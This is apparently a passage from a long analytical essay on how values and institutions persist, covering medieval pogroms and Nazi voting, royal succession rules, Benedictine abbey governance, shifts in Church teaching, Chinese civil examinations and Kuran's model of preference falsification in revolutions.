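| Jews deported, per 100 living there in 1933 | 35.6 | 24.2 |
| Synagogue damaged or destroyed in 1938, where there was one | 93.8% | 79.1% |

The researchers preferred the 1928 election to later ones because the Nazi Party afterwards toned down its antisemitism to attract protest voters. After they adjusted for town population and the shares of Jews and Protestants, towns with a medieval pogrom were still 6 percentage points more likely to have one in the 1920s, and their Nazi vote was 1.4 points higher.

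The first row of the table depends on small numbers, 19 towns out of 232 compared with one out of 88. Two more attacks in the second group would have reduced the ratio from about seven to less than two and a half. Of the 232 towns with a medieval pogrom, 213 had none in the 1920s. If anything lasted, it was a difference in how likely towns were to turn violent when hostility rose across the country.

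Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the 17th century. Voigtländer and Voth think that parents passed their attitudes towards Jews on to their children in small towns where few outsiders settled. The link was weaker in Hanseatic trading cities and in towns that grew quickly after 1750, which fits this explanation. But some of the transmission was organised. Passion plays often portrayed Jews as the killers of Christ, and the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a massacre of its Jews every year until 1968.

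The economist Morgan Kelly made the main statistical objection in *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), a critique of research that traces modern differences between places to the distant past. The medieval pogroms are its opening example. Neighbouring towns tend to resemble each other in religion, wealth and politics, so 325 towns provide far fewer than 325 independent pieces of evidence. If medieval violence was common in one region and Nazi voting was later common there for some other reason, a standard analysis could wrongly show a strong link between them.

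Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, tested how serious this is by generating pairs of unrelated variables with realistic geographical patterns. With no correction for those patterns, 38% of the tests passed the usual threshold for a real effect, when no more than about 5% should have. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly applied three checks for geographical trends to 25 studies from leading journals. The effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the best-known results lost statistical significance. Those figures describe the 25 studies as a group, so they don't settle whether any particular one is wrong.

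In the original paper, Voigtländer and Voth partly answered this by also comparing each town that had a medieval pogrom with the two nearest towns that had none, typically about 20 miles away. The towns with a medieval pogrom were 8 percentage points more likely to have one in the 1920s, and their Nazi vote share was 1.2 points higher. A trend across a whole region can't easily explain differences between such close neighbours. However, the comparison reuses the same 90 or so towns without a medieval pogrom, and only one of them had a pogrom in the 1920s, so it provides less independent evidence than the number of pairs suggests.

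What We Owe the Future's *Persistence a critical review* (2023) examines whether a difference really persisted in this study and several others, whether the historical event caused it, and whether culture carried it. Comparing neighbouring towns helps most with the first question. The second is harder, because the plague-era pogroms may have revealed an older hostility without adding to it. If the difference did persist, it lasted for centuries without a coherent agent behind it, but it was a modest difference between towns, and trade and migration weakened it.

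## How did dynasties survive rulers who wanted different things?

The death of a ruler was dangerous for any royal family, because powerful men might fight over who came next. Kokkonen and Sundell (2020), in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe*, measured this danger in 28 states over 800 years. They relied on natural deaths, since the murder of a king may be part of a conflict that has already begun. They found that successions substantially raised the risk of civil war. A dynasty that lasted for centuries had to survive dozens of successions, with heirs whose policies nobody could predict.

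### The heir as remedy and threat

Kings depended on nobles, generals and ministers, and rewarded their loyalty with land, offices and money. A noble who serves an ageing king wants the rewards to continue under the next one. If nobody knows who will inherit, the nobles can't agree in advance on whom to support. This coordination problem gives each of them reason to prepare for a fight. One may even plot against the living king, because a successful plotter becomes the person others rally to.

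Naming an heir settles who should rule next but creates another problem. The heir gains the throne as soon as the king dies, and in the meantime he can gather supporters at court. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952. Elizabeth I of England was reluctant to name a successor. As the political scientist Jørgen Møller recounts on OUPblog, she complained that her people "have their eyes fixed upon the person who is next to succeed". Many modern dictators, including some communist leaders, have put off naming one for the same reason.

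An heir's age partly determines how dangerous he is. Suppose the king is 50, everyone expects to live to 65, and half of all coups succeed, with the plotter killed if he fails. A son of 25 who waits will inherit at 40 and reign for 25 years. If he attempts a coup now, he has an even chance of reigning for 40 years, or 20 years on average, so he does better to wait. The king's brother, who is 48, would inherit at 63 and reign for two years. A coup would give him an even chance of reigning for 17 years, or 8.5 on average, so he has good reason to attempt one.

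The economist Gordon Tullock used this reasoning in 1987 to explain the appeal of primogeniture. The rule identifies one heir in advance, so the nobles know whom to support. The heir is usually a generation younger than the king, so he can wait for the throne. Both problems arise because rulers die, and an AI system might not have to.

The main alternatives to primogeniture in medieval Europe each left one problem unsolved. In an elective monarchy, the nobles chose the king, usually from the royal family. He had no crown prince to fear, but nobody knew who would win the next election. Under agnatic seniority, the throne passed to the king's brothers, from eldest to youngest, and then to the eldest brother's eldest son. Everyone knew who was next, but he was often nearly as old as the king. Both rules were attractive because they were more likely than primogeniture to produce an adult who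 could lead an army.

Even a young heir may strike if he expects his father to remove him. *Last step to the throne* (Zhou 2021) models the mutual fear between ruler and heir. A ruler has little to fear from a weak heir, and a dying ruler has no reason to replace a strong one. The dangerous period is in between, when the heir has gained power and the ruler is still healthy. Zhou counts 27 crown princes in Chinese history who lost their titles, 21 of whom were later executed. In the model, a fixed order of succession can reduce conflict by making the heir more secure, but it can also increase conflict by preventing the ruler from waiting for a safe moment to name him.

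### Why opponents back the same heir

A game shows how a rule of succession can hold among people who disagree. A king has died. Noble 1 wants toleration for a religious minority and favours the king's brother, who would grant it. Noble 2 wants the minority expelled and favours the king's cousin. Nobody knows what the eldest son thinks about the minority. Each noble must choose whom to back before he learns the other's choice. If they back the same man, he becomes king peacefully. Otherwise, a war ruins them both. Each cell gives Noble 1's payoff first, then Noble 2's.

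| | Noble 2 backs the brother | Noble 2 backs the son | Noble 2 backs the cousin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noble 1 backs the brother | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Noble 1 backs the son | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Noble 1 backs the cousin | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |

Suppose first that there is no rule, and each noble thinks the other is equally likely to back any of the three candidates. Noble 1 expects a payoff of 4/3 from backing the brother, 2/3 from backing the son and 1/3 from backing the cousin, so he backs the brother. Noble 2 backs the cousin for the same reason, and they go to war.

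Now suppose that eldest sons have always inherited. The son is then a focal point, an option people converge on because each expects the others to choose it. A noble who is sure that the other will back the son gets 2 by doing the same and 0 by backing anyone else. The arrangement is self-enforcing, because each participant has reason to keep it as long as the others do, even if the nobles dislike the son or have different aims.

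The nobles don't have to be certain of each other either. Let p be the probability that Noble 1 thinks Noble 2 will back the son, with the remainder split evenly between the brother and the cousin. Backing the son is worth 2p to Noble 1 and backing the brother is worth 4 × (1 − p)/2, so the son is the better choice if p is above 1/2. If the son is a fool whose reign would be worth only 0.5 to each noble, p has to be above 0.8. An incompetent heir can still inherit peacefully, but only if the nobles are more confident that others will follow the rule.

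Backing the brother would be just as stable if custom favored him, so the game explains why an established rule survives but not why a kingdom has that particular rule. The 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal wrote similarly in his *Pensées* that people follow old laws because there is only one set of them, which leaves nothing to quarrel about, not because they are the soundest. He thought rules of succession began when the winners of a struggle for power wanted to stop fighting.

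The arrangement fails if a noble would rather fight than accept the heir. Many French Catholics felt that way about Henri IV until he converted. It also fails if the rule doesn't clearly identify one person. The Hundred Years' War began in 1337 partly because England and France disagreed about whether a claim to the French throne could pass through a woman.

### What happened to 961 monarchs

In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) tested Tullock's argument on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic rivals murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

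| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign, in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap to successor, in years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |
| Followed by a son | 56% | 25% | 22% |

These percentages could mislead, because the murder of kings became rarer over the same centuries in which primogeniture spread. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore used a Cox model, which compares monarchs who have reigned for the same length of time:

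h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the hazard rate for deposition after t years on the throne, h₀(t) is the rate in a reference case, and each x is a feature such as the succession rule or the presence of a parliament. Each feature multiplies the risk by exp(b). When the model adjusted only for changes over time, exp(b) for primogeniture compared with election was 0.25, meaning a 75% lower risk. When it also adjusted for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, the risk was 63% lower. Under agnatic seniority, the risk was roughly double that under election in the simpler model, but not significantly different in the fuller one.

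Secure kings may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture, so the rule could be a result of stability as well as a cause. Comparing periods within the same state partly answers this objection. Twelve states changed their rule, and in the strictest of these comparisons the risk was 66% lower under primogeniture than under election. However, a state could have adopted primogeniture just as its kings were growing stronger for other reasons. The researchers also counted a new succession law only if an heir had inherited under it and kept the throne for a year, so laws that failed immediately do not count against primogeniture.

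Kings succeeded by brothers were about four times as likely to have been deposed as kings succeeded by sons. This would make sense if sons could wait longer for the throne than brothers could. But rebels who overthrow a king have little reason to crown his son, so the figure probably exaggerates how much a young heir protected his father.

The fate of the states themselves looks even more one-sided:

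| Succession rule | States | Still independent in 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture throughout | 19 | 10 |
| Election or agnatic seniority throughout | 11 | 0 |
| Changed rule | 12 | 5 |

Of the nine primogeniture states that disappeared, only Mallorca was conquered. The other eight united peacefully with other states, nearly always because one ruler inherited both. Foreign enemies conquered nine of the eleven states in the second row. Poland adopted primogeniture in 1791, but its neighbours took over the country before anyone could inherit under the new law.

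Kokkonen and Sundell call this evidence tentative, with good reason. In the 11th and 12th centuries, foreign enemies deposed more kings in states with primogeniture than in others, perhaps because the rule put inexperienced men in charge of armies. The table lists the Byzantine Empire as a failure, although it lasted more than a thousand years. The Byzantine Empire, Serbia and Bosnia all fell to the Ottomans, who did not use primogeniture either. Proximity to a powerful neighbour may explain some of these losses better than the succession rule does.

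The two researchers later wrote *The Politics of Succession* (2022) with Møller. Their summary of the book, *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, reports that across 27 monarchies, primogeniture went with fewer civil wars at successions, fewer coups and longer-lived dynasties. They argue that it took hold in Europe largely because the Catholic Church insisted on monogamy, which left kings with fewer sons to choose from. In a review of the book, the medieval historian Jonathan Lyon (2023) objects that this account treats the Church as a single-minded actor, when it consisted of a huge number of people with different opinions and agendas. Lyon also notes that the book does not easily explain China, one of the most stable states in history, which did not use primogeniture.

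### Chinese emperors and Ottoman sultans

Chinese emperors could usually choose which of their sons would succeed them. The political scientist Yuhua Wang compiled data on Chinese rulers from 221 BC to 1911 and, in *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit* on the Broadstreet blog, compared them with European and Islamic rulers. The emperors had seven sons on average, and over 80% had at least one. Among those who relied on hereditary succession, only 45% were followed by their first-born son. Yet the emperors stayed in power about as long as European monarchs. Wang suspects the younger sons who inherited were often more competent, although the figures on birth order aren't evidence of that.

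Monogamy made European dynasties more fragile in one respect, because it made kings more likely to die without a son. According to Acharya and Lee's *Path Dependence in European Development*, distant male relatives often then challenged closer female or female-line relatives, and these disputes turned into wars. China's imperial families seldom lacked sons, but choosing one as heir gave the others a reason to compete.

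Chen and Lin (2026), in *A Quantitative History of Regicide in China*, studied 1,948 rulers of 448 Chinese states between 1046 BC and 1911 and found that 35.7% died unnaturally. Peasant uprisings caused only 1.4% of these deaths, and relatives, ministers and invading armies caused the rest. The rate of regicide they found in China is generally higher than Europe's, whereas Wang found Chinese and European rulers equally secure. These results need not conflict, because Wang measured depositions and length of rule, and over a shorter period.

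Chinese rulers who appointed a successor were less likely to die violently. Kokkonen and Sundell concluded that a European king was safer with no clear heir than with one of about his own age. The difference makes sense if most Chinese heirs were sons, who were young enough to wait to inherit.

A dynasty can be very secure even if its individual rulers are not. The Ottoman family held its throne for about six centuries under succession rules that endangered almost everyone in it. In the 15th and 16th centuries, princes fought for the throne, and the winner often had his brothers killed. From the 17th century, the throne usually passed to the oldest man in the family. Islamic rulers were far less secure than European ones, and in Wang's data their chance of being deposed reached almost 60% in the 18th century. But when Ottoman soldiers and officials overthrew a sultan, they replaced him with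 one of his relatives.

### What happened to their policies

One could object that these dynasties preserved only their own hold on power, and their record on policy mostly supports this. In England, Edward VI made the Church thoroughly Protestant, his half-sister Mary I restored Catholicism after 1553, and their half-sister Elizabeth I restored Protestantism after 1558. Edward had tried to prevent a Catholic restoration by leaving the throne to Lady Jane Grey, a Protestant relative. But her support collapsed within two weeks of his death. Many Protestants backed Mary as the lawful heir, and so lost the religious policy they wanted.

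Cases like this are easier to find than systematic measurements of policy across reigns. The nearest large study, *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025), examines how well states performed. It uses ratings of 339 reigns in 13 states by Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who graded each monarch's intelligence and the condition of the state. Woods may have thought a king clever because his country prospered, so the study also uses changes in territory and urban population. To separate a monarch's ability from other influences on the state's performance, it uses how inbred the monarch was. Royal families intermarried for generations without knowing the harm it did, and hereditary succession put their children on the throne regardless of talent.

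By this method, an increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's ability led to a 16% gain in territory and a 14% gain in urban population during the reign. Carlos II of Spain, who was as inbred as a child of siblings, presided over misery and decline. Carlos III, whose parents were only distant cousins, was one of the most successful rulers of his time. But Ottinger and Voigtländer found that ability made almost no difference where parliaments or other bodies substantially limited the monarch.

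Two equally able kings could pursue opposite aims, so a country's performance is an imperfect guide to its policies. Still, if a country's fortunes rose and fell with the talent of whoever inherited it, the succession rule preserved little beyond the succession itself. Continuity in how a country was governed seems to have depended more on the institutions around the king.

Holding on to power could even damage what earlier rulers had built. Wang argues in the Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power* that Chinese emperors faced a trade-off between a long reign and a strong state. Strong elites might assassinate an emperor, so to protect himself he had to break up the networks that let them act together, which weakened the state. The Qing emperors, who ruled from 1644 to 1911, were among the longest-reigning monarchs in the world, but their government collected little tax and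 suffered rebellion and foreign domination.

The objection goes too far if it implies that a dynasty preserves no values. Wanting one's descendants to rule is a value, although a narrow one, and it helped create the French custom. The early Capetians' throne was formally elective, and they often had their sons crowned during their own lifetimes. Ottinger and Voigtländer date France's adoption of primogeniture to 1222, more than two centuries after Hugh Capet became king. Once nobles expected each other to follow the rule, it could survive kings who wanted something else, such as Charles VI.

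Monarchy also outlasted individual royal families. Root (2017), in *Network assemblage of regime stability and resilience*, argues that bargains within one kingdom can't explain this, because marriage connected Europe's royal houses in a network. When the Tudors or the Stuarts died out, another family in the network could take over. Neighbouring monarchs strongly opposed Dutch and French attempts to found republics. The Habsburgs and the Bourbons competed for centuries, but both had an interest in a Europe governed by kings.

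## How did churches and religious orders keep their rules while their members changed?

Benedictine monks can't marry, so an abbey, unlike a dynasty, has to recruit its successors from outside. Abbeys have done this for more than a thousand years under a rule that Benedict of Nursia wrote in Italy in about 530. The Catholic Church, to which they belong, is even older and holds that its central teachings do not change. The abbeys are a good case for studying how an organisation outlasts its members, and the Church is a good case for studying how much of what an organisation teaches survives.

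### A written rule and an abbot to apply it

*The Rule of St. Benedict*, as translated in the Medieval Sourcebook, sets out a monk's day in detail, down to the number of psalms at night prayers in winter, but it leaves many decisions to the abbot, who heads the monastery. Each monk gets a pound of bread a day, but the abbot may allow more after heavy work, and he decides what clothes the climate requires. On important matters he must hear the whole community's advice before deciding himself. Benedict had read that monks shouldn't drink wine at all, but the monks of his time would not accept this, so he allowed them a little under half a litre a day. A rule this flexible could suit monasteries in the Alps as well as in Italy, which gave later monks less reason to rewrite it.

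The abbot had no authority to replace the Rule. Chapter 64, published by CCEL as *Of the Election of the Abbot*, requires him to keep it "in all its detail". Monks also heard the Rule often. An edition from Lumen Learning gives three dates a year for reading each chapter, so a community that follows them hears the whole Rule every four months.

In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, a meeting of bishops under Pope Innocent III, banned new religious orders and required anyone founding a monastery to adopt a rule the Church had already approved. In *A New Concept of Monastic Organization*, Schmidt (2018) writes that one of the council's two clear aims in reforming monastic life was to preserve the existing orders.

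### Choosing and training monks

Benedict told his monks not to make entry easy. A newcomer had to keep knocking for four or five days and put up with insults. After a few days in the guest quarters, he joined the novices, or trainee monks. An older monk watched him and warned him how hard the life would be. The monks read him the Rule after two months, again six months later, and a third time four months after that. He was free to go until he promised to obey the Rule, after which he could never leave.

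Modern abbeys take longer to admit a monk for life. *The Corporate Governance of Benedictine Abbeys* (Rost, Inauen and colleagues, 2008) describes a stay of a few months, a year of probation and three years under temporary vows, after which the community decides whether to accept the candidate permanently. Training continues at meals, where a monk reads aloud from the Bible, philosophy or the history of the abbey.

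This process makes the abbeys weaker evidence that lock-in needs no coherent agent. Monks may have disagreed about other things, but the abbey had picked them for their willingness to keep the Rule and then spent years strengthening that willingness. If they were coherent on that one point, the abbey produced much of that coherence in each generation, as ideological states later tried to do with examinations in their official doctrine. The process was far from perfect, since parents could give a young son to a monastery and many monks ignored the Rule.

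### Bad abbots and outside inspectors

A monastery could survive a bad abbot because the office did not belong to him. The monks elected him, and he couldn't leave the post to a relative. If they chose someone who would tolerate their vices, Benedict's instructions in the Rule were for the local bishop, neighbouring abbots or other Christians to install a better man. He allowed either the whole community or a small part of it with better judgment to choose the abbot, but he did not explain how to tell whose judgment was better.

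Inauen, Rost and colleagues (2010), in *A Monastic Perspective on Corporate Governance*, studied the abbots of Engelberg, a Swiss abbey that dates from 1120. One of them, Johann Strin, squandered its fortune in the 1440s and spent more time with women in Lucerne than in his monastery. In 1488, under another incompetent abbot, the people of the valley revolted. The researchers used historical chronicles to sort the abbots into good and poor ones:

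| | Good abbots | Poor abbots |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in office, in years | 19.4 | 7.5 |
| Owed their election to outside manipulation | 11% | 67% |
| Came from outside Engelberg | 18% | 40% |
| Had a poor or unremarkable record before election | 6% | 79% |

They conclude that the abbey was good at removing poor leaders. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the chroniclers knew how each abbot's career had ended. They were likely to think badly of a man the monks had forced out after a few years, and an abbot who governed for decades had more time to achieve something. Powerful outsiders may also have interfered most when the abbey was already in trouble. But Engelberg outlived Strin and still had about forty monks in 2010.

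Benedict relied on a monastery's neighbours to notice when something was wrong, but the council of 1215 made inspection regular. According to the translation of its decrees in the Medieval Sourcebook, the heads of monasteries in each province had to meet every three years and appoint visitors to inspect every abbey. If the visitors thought an abbot should be removed, they told the bishop, and if the bishop did nothing, they told the pope.

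These inspections, called visitations, continue today. *How a multiple orientation of control reduces governance failures* (Inauen, Osterloh and colleagues, 2015) reports that Benedictine houses receive one every 5.3 years on average. The visitors announce it in advance, talk to every monk, check the finances and discuss their findings with the community. The study surveyed 106 Catholic men's communities in Austria, Germany and Switzerland around the time of the sexual abuse scandals of 2010. Fourteen of them had abuse cases with substantial numbers of victims and perpetrators, and the researchers assume that many members knew and kept quiet. Communities without scandals or serious breaches of their rules tended to use visitations to examine spiritual life, while the others concentrated more on business. This comparison is only suggestive because it includes just 14 communities with abuse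 cases. But the scandals leave little doubt that a community can keep up its prayers, elections and inspections while its members break its most basic rules.

### Property without heirs

A monk could own nothing under the Rule, not even a pen, and he had no lawful children to provide for. When an abbot died, the land stayed with the abbey, so no family had to divide it or fight over it. But an abbot could still sell land to pay for his luxuries. The Rule kept its ban on private property throughout, even though practice sometimes moved far from it. Rost and colleagues found that individual monks at times held excessive private wealth. Some communities turned their abbey into a collegiate church, whose clergy could legally own property.

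### How long the abbeys lasted

Rost and colleagues gathered data on all 133 Benedictine men's abbeys that had ever existed in Bavaria, Baden-Württemberg and German-speaking Switzerland, which had lasted 604 years on average. They then left out the years before 1000, when a distinct Benedictine way of life had not yet developed. They ignored temporary closures but counted an abbey that closed completely and later reopened as two foundations. This produced 150 foundations lasting 463 years on average, compared with 298 years for the empires in Ciliberti's data.

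| What happened | Foundations | Average life in years |
|---|---|---|
| Still open in 2008 | 25 | 287 so far |
| Closed because of outside forces | 79 | 568 |
| Failed through mismanagement | 20 | 387 |
| Became a collegiate church | 11 | 313 |
| Lost control, for example in a hostile takeover | 9 | 325 |
| Closed voluntarily | 6 | 540 |

Mismanagement, conversion and loss of control account for 40 closures, or about a quarter. The researchers attribute these to failures of internal control, which include running out of money or recruits as well as misconduct. They concede that the abbeys' wealth and bad reputation may have encouraged rulers to close them, so internal failings may have contributed to more than a quarter of the closures.

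Most of the other closures came in two waves. Protestant rulers shut monasteries during the Reformation, and German governments seized many more at the start of the 19th century. More than 40 of the abbeys closed in 1802 and 1803 alone. An abbey that opened in 1100 and closed in 1803 lasted 703 years, however well or badly it was run. The average of 463 years therefore reflects the dates of a few political upheavals as well as how well the Benedictines governed their abbeys. The adjusted figure also leaves out 14 abbeys that had disappeared by about 1000, several of them after only a century or so.

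The study's biggest weakness is that it has no comparison group. All the abbeys followed the same Rule and had similar institutions, so the data can't show whether elections, training or visitations helped them last. The researchers left out convents of Benedictine nuns, which might have provided a comparison, because the convents were governed differently. In their later paper, Inauen and colleagues point out that half of the American companies listed on stock markets between 1978 and 2004 had existed for less than 23 years. But that figure measures how old the companies were while still trading, not how long they eventually lasted, and a company may disappear because its owners sold it for a good price.

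Some abbeys reopened after everyone who had known them had died. Hungarian raiders destroyed Metten, in Bavaria, in about 910. It reopened in 1157, closed in 1803, reopened in 1840 and still exists. Nobody from the first community could have trained the monks of 1157, but the Rule had survived the loss of the abbey because many other monasteries had copies of it and lived by it.

### A rule that held and a teaching that moved

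In 1139 the Second Lateran Council declared that priests could not validly marry. It also banned usury, which then meant any profit on a loan. The marriage rule still applies in the Latin Church, by far the largest part of the Catholic Church, but the usury ban had almost no practical force by the 19th century.

Many medieval priests lived with women despite the ban on marriage. The council of 1215 ordered strict punishment for unchaste clergy, so that the hope of an easy pardon would not tempt them. The Council of Trent reaffirmed the ban in 1563, after Protestants had abandoned it, and the 1983 Code of Canon Law retains it. However, Eastern Catholic churches ordain married men, and popes have allowed some married Protestant ministers to become priests after converting. Even so, the rule has lasted for almost nine centuries, although it is much easier to show that it stayed in force than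 that priests obeyed it.

The history of usury is different. In *Experience and the Development of Moral Doctrine* (1999), John T. Noonan, an American judge and historian of Church law, writes that the ban was at first so strict that even hoping to profit from a loan was a mortal sin, and a lender had to return his gains before God would forgive him. When the preacher Bernardino of Siena denounced usurers in 1425, people told him the city could not exist without them.

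Theologians began to find ways around the ban in the 16th century. The Church had always allowed a person to invest in a merchant's business and share the profit, because an investor might lose the money. Some theologians now argued that the investor could also insure against that loss. Someone who invested 100 florins on these terms would get them back even if the business failed, and a share of the profit if it succeeded, which is very close to a loan at interest. Others argued that lenders could charge for the profit they could have made elsewhere, and later for the risk of lending itself. Several popes rejected these arguments, but the theologians won. By the time Benedict XIV repeated the old rule in the encyclical *Vix pervenit* in 1745, it had so many exceptions that little was left to enforce. When priests in the 19th century asked Rome what to do about people who confessed to making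 money from loans, Rome told them to leave these people alone.

Noonan thinks theologians listened to merchants, bankers, governments and missionaries and accepted one exception to the ban after another. Nobody had set out to abolish it. This is value drift through interpretation, which can also happen when courts reinterpret a constitution.

Celibacy was probably easier to preserve than the usury ban because marriages are public and the Church decides whom to ordain. The usury ban applied to people all over Europe who needed credit, and it depended on what counted as a loan. Celibacy lasted better even though Catholic theologians generally regard it as a discipline that a pope could change, whereas the Church had presented the ban on usury as part of natural law.

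### Development or reversal

John Henry Newman, an English theologian who became a Catholic in 1845, argued in *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* that doctrine can change and remain faithful to its origins, because believers discover over time what its original ideas imply. He proposed seven tests to distinguish genuine development from corruption, such as whether the original principles continue and whether the later form protects the earlier one. Swaner, reviewing Noonan's book *A Church That Can and Cannot Change*, notes that Newman did not consider whether moral teaching develops too. Noonan did, and argued that the Church had come to reject what it once taught on slavery, usury and religious liberty.

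In *Development or Reversal?*, a review of the same book in First Things, Cardinal Avery Dulles argued that the Church's moral principles stay constant while their application changes with society. The usury ban protected the poor from exploitation, and the Church still condemns exorbitant interest. When commerce created a new kind of lending, the Church in his view refined its teaching without overturning it.

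Religious liberty is harder to explain this way. Leo X condemned Martin Luther's claim that burning heretics was against the will of the Spirit, and as late as 1940 a prominent American priest defended an ideal state's duty to suppress heresy. But in 1965 the bishops at the Second Vatican Council voted 2,308 to 70 to declare that everyone has a right to religious belief free from coercion. Dulles replied that 19th-century popes had condemned religious freedom because they were fighting hostile secular governments, and that the council recognised a right to be free of coercion, not a right to be wrong. This is a reasonable account of the 19th century, but it doesn't explain how a Church with a principle against coercing consciences had handed heretics over to be burned.

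Noonan and Dulles agree on much of the history and differ mainly over how broadly to describe a teaching. The Church kept the principle of lending justly but not the rule against taking profit on a loan. Broader principles are easier to call constant but give less guidance. Wording, offices and procedures survived more reliably than meaning. The papacy and confession both outlived the medieval ban on usury, and in the 19th century Rome used them to stop priests from enforcing it.

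## How did ideological states outlast belief in their ideology?

Benedictine monks watched a newcomer for about a year before accepting him, because they wanted men who were willing to live by the Rule. Imperial China, by contrast, chose many of its officials by marking their essays in government examinations, which ran from about 605 to 1905. For much of that time, a candidate's success depended on how well he knew the Confucian classics, and the examiners had no way to see what he believed.

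### Examinations in imperial China

Before 221 BC, the followers of Confucius were one of many schools competing for rulers' attention. The first emperor of the Qin dynasty preferred the Legalists, who trusted in strict laws and harsh punishments, and he ordered books from rival schools burned. The Han dynasty soon replaced the Qin. Its Emperor Wu, who reigned from 141 to 87 BC, created official posts for experts in five Confucian classics and founded an academy to train future officials in them.

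The examinations later turned this official approval into a career path. Under the Ming and Qing dynasties, which ruled from 1368, a candidate had to pass locally, then in the provincial capital and finally in the imperial capital. He memorised the classics and explained passages from them in line with the commentaries of Zhu Xi, a philosopher who died in 1200. Passing locally freed him from forced labour and from beatings by magistrates, and passing at the higher levels could bring an office that made his whole family rich.

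A family that thought Zhu Xi was wrong still had reason to teach its sons his commentaries, because other families would teach them and examiners would mark by them. An examiner with private doubts had reason to mark by them too, since his superiors could punish him for passing unorthodox essays and his own rank depended on the same learning. The men who passed became the next examiners. The arrangement was self-enforcing, like the nobles' support for a king's eldest son, and it worked even if nobody believed Zhu Xi was right. Wang Yangming passed the highest examination in 1499 and became famous for a philosophy that contradicted Zhu Xi's, but the commentaries remained the standard for another four centuries.

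Many candidates were no doubt sincere, and years of memorising the classics may have made believers of others. But there is some evidence that career prospects mattered more than belief. The Qing court abolished the examinations in 1905, and the dynasty fell within seven years. In *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (2016), the economists Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia compared 262 prefectures with different quotas for how many men could pass at the entry level. Prefectures with larger quotas relative to their population, where people had lost the most chances of advancement, were more likely to produce revolutionaries after the abolition and to have uprisings in 1911. If belief in Confucian teaching had been holding the system together, these prefectures should have been among the most loyal.

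In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill uses the rise of Confucianism as an example of value lock-in. Confucianism defeated many rival schools and then kept its official standing for most of the next two thousand years. Historians have questioned the usual account of that victory. Liang Cai argues in *Witchcraft and the Rise of the First Confucian Empire* (2014) that Confucians were a powerless minority at Emperor Wu's court and gained high office only after a witchcraft scandal at the end of his reign had destroyed much of the existing elite. Cai's account dates the victory later and makes it look more accidental, which fits MacAskill's broader point that a society's values can depend on chance events.

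The doctrine itself also kept changing, which is a bigger problem for the example. Michael Nylan, another historian of the period, doubts that the Han state had a single Confucian orthodoxy to preserve. In the 1190s the Song government banned Zhu Xi's teaching as "false learning", and in 1313 a Mongol emperor made Zhu's commentaries the examination standard. The classics and their official status lasted much longer than any one interpretation of them.

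### When everyone hides what they think

Communist governments expected ordinary citizens to march, vote and applaud, and many did so without believing in the cause. When social or political pressure leads people to publicly express views they do not privately hold, this is called preference falsification. Kuran (1989) used it in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions take people by surprise.

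In his model, a person's private view x lies between 0, for complete agreement with the government, and 1, for complete agreement with the opposition. In public, the person must pick a side. Each side rewards its supporters, and the rewards grow with its share of public support. But people also dislike misrepresenting themselves, and more so the further their public position is from their private one. They ignore the effect of their choice on the country, because one person hardly ever decides who wins. If a person expects a share S of the public to side with the opposition, joining it is at least as good as supporting the government when

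F(S) + N(x) ≥ f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F stands for the opposition's rewards, f for the government's, and N for the value of staying true to one's own view. In the simplest case, each function returns its input, so the condition is S + x ≥ (1 − S) + (1 − x), which simplifies to S ≥ 1 − x. Someone with a private view of 0.8 would join the opposition once they expected at least 20% of the public to do so, which makes 20% their threshold. A convinced supporter of the government with a private view of 0.1 would have a threshold of 90%.

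Ten people are enough to show what follows. Suppose that each will protest after seeing a certain number of others protest:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others needed | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Person 1 protests alone. Persons 2 and 3 each need to see two protesters before they join, so they stay home, and so does everyone else. The government appears to have the support of nine people in ten.

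Suppose a policeman insults person 2, whose threshold falls from 2 to 1. Person 2 joins person 1. Person 3 sees two protesters and joins, which makes three, enough for person 4 to join, and so on up to person 9. Only person 10, who would need to see ten others, stays loyal. The average threshold has fallen from 4.7 to 4.6, and open opposition has risen from one person to nine.

Much larger changes can have no effect. If a rise in food prices had instead lowered the thresholds of persons 5 to 9 to 2, only person 1 would have protested, and the government would have looked as safe as before. The government also can't undo the collapse by apologising to person 2. Even if person 2's threshold goes back up to 2, person 2 will keep protesting because eight other people are now protesting too.

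Kuran's main evidence is that well-informed people badly misjudged real revolutions. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, 16 months before he fled. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Lenin, speaking in Switzerland a few weeks before the Tsar fell in 1917, predicted that people his age would not live to see the revolution. After a revolution, people reveal grievances they had hidden, so historians can easily find causes that make it look inevitable.

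### The collapse of 1989

Kuran's paper appeared a few months before the governments of Eastern Europe fell. In January 1989 Erich Honecker, the East German leader, said the Berlin Wall could stand for another hundred years. Several thousand people demonstrated in Leipzig in late September. About 70,000 marched there on 9 October, and the security forces did not shoot. By the end of the month the crowds had grown to hundreds of thousands, and on 9 November the Wall opened. A few months later, 76% of East Germans polled by the Allensbach Institute said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

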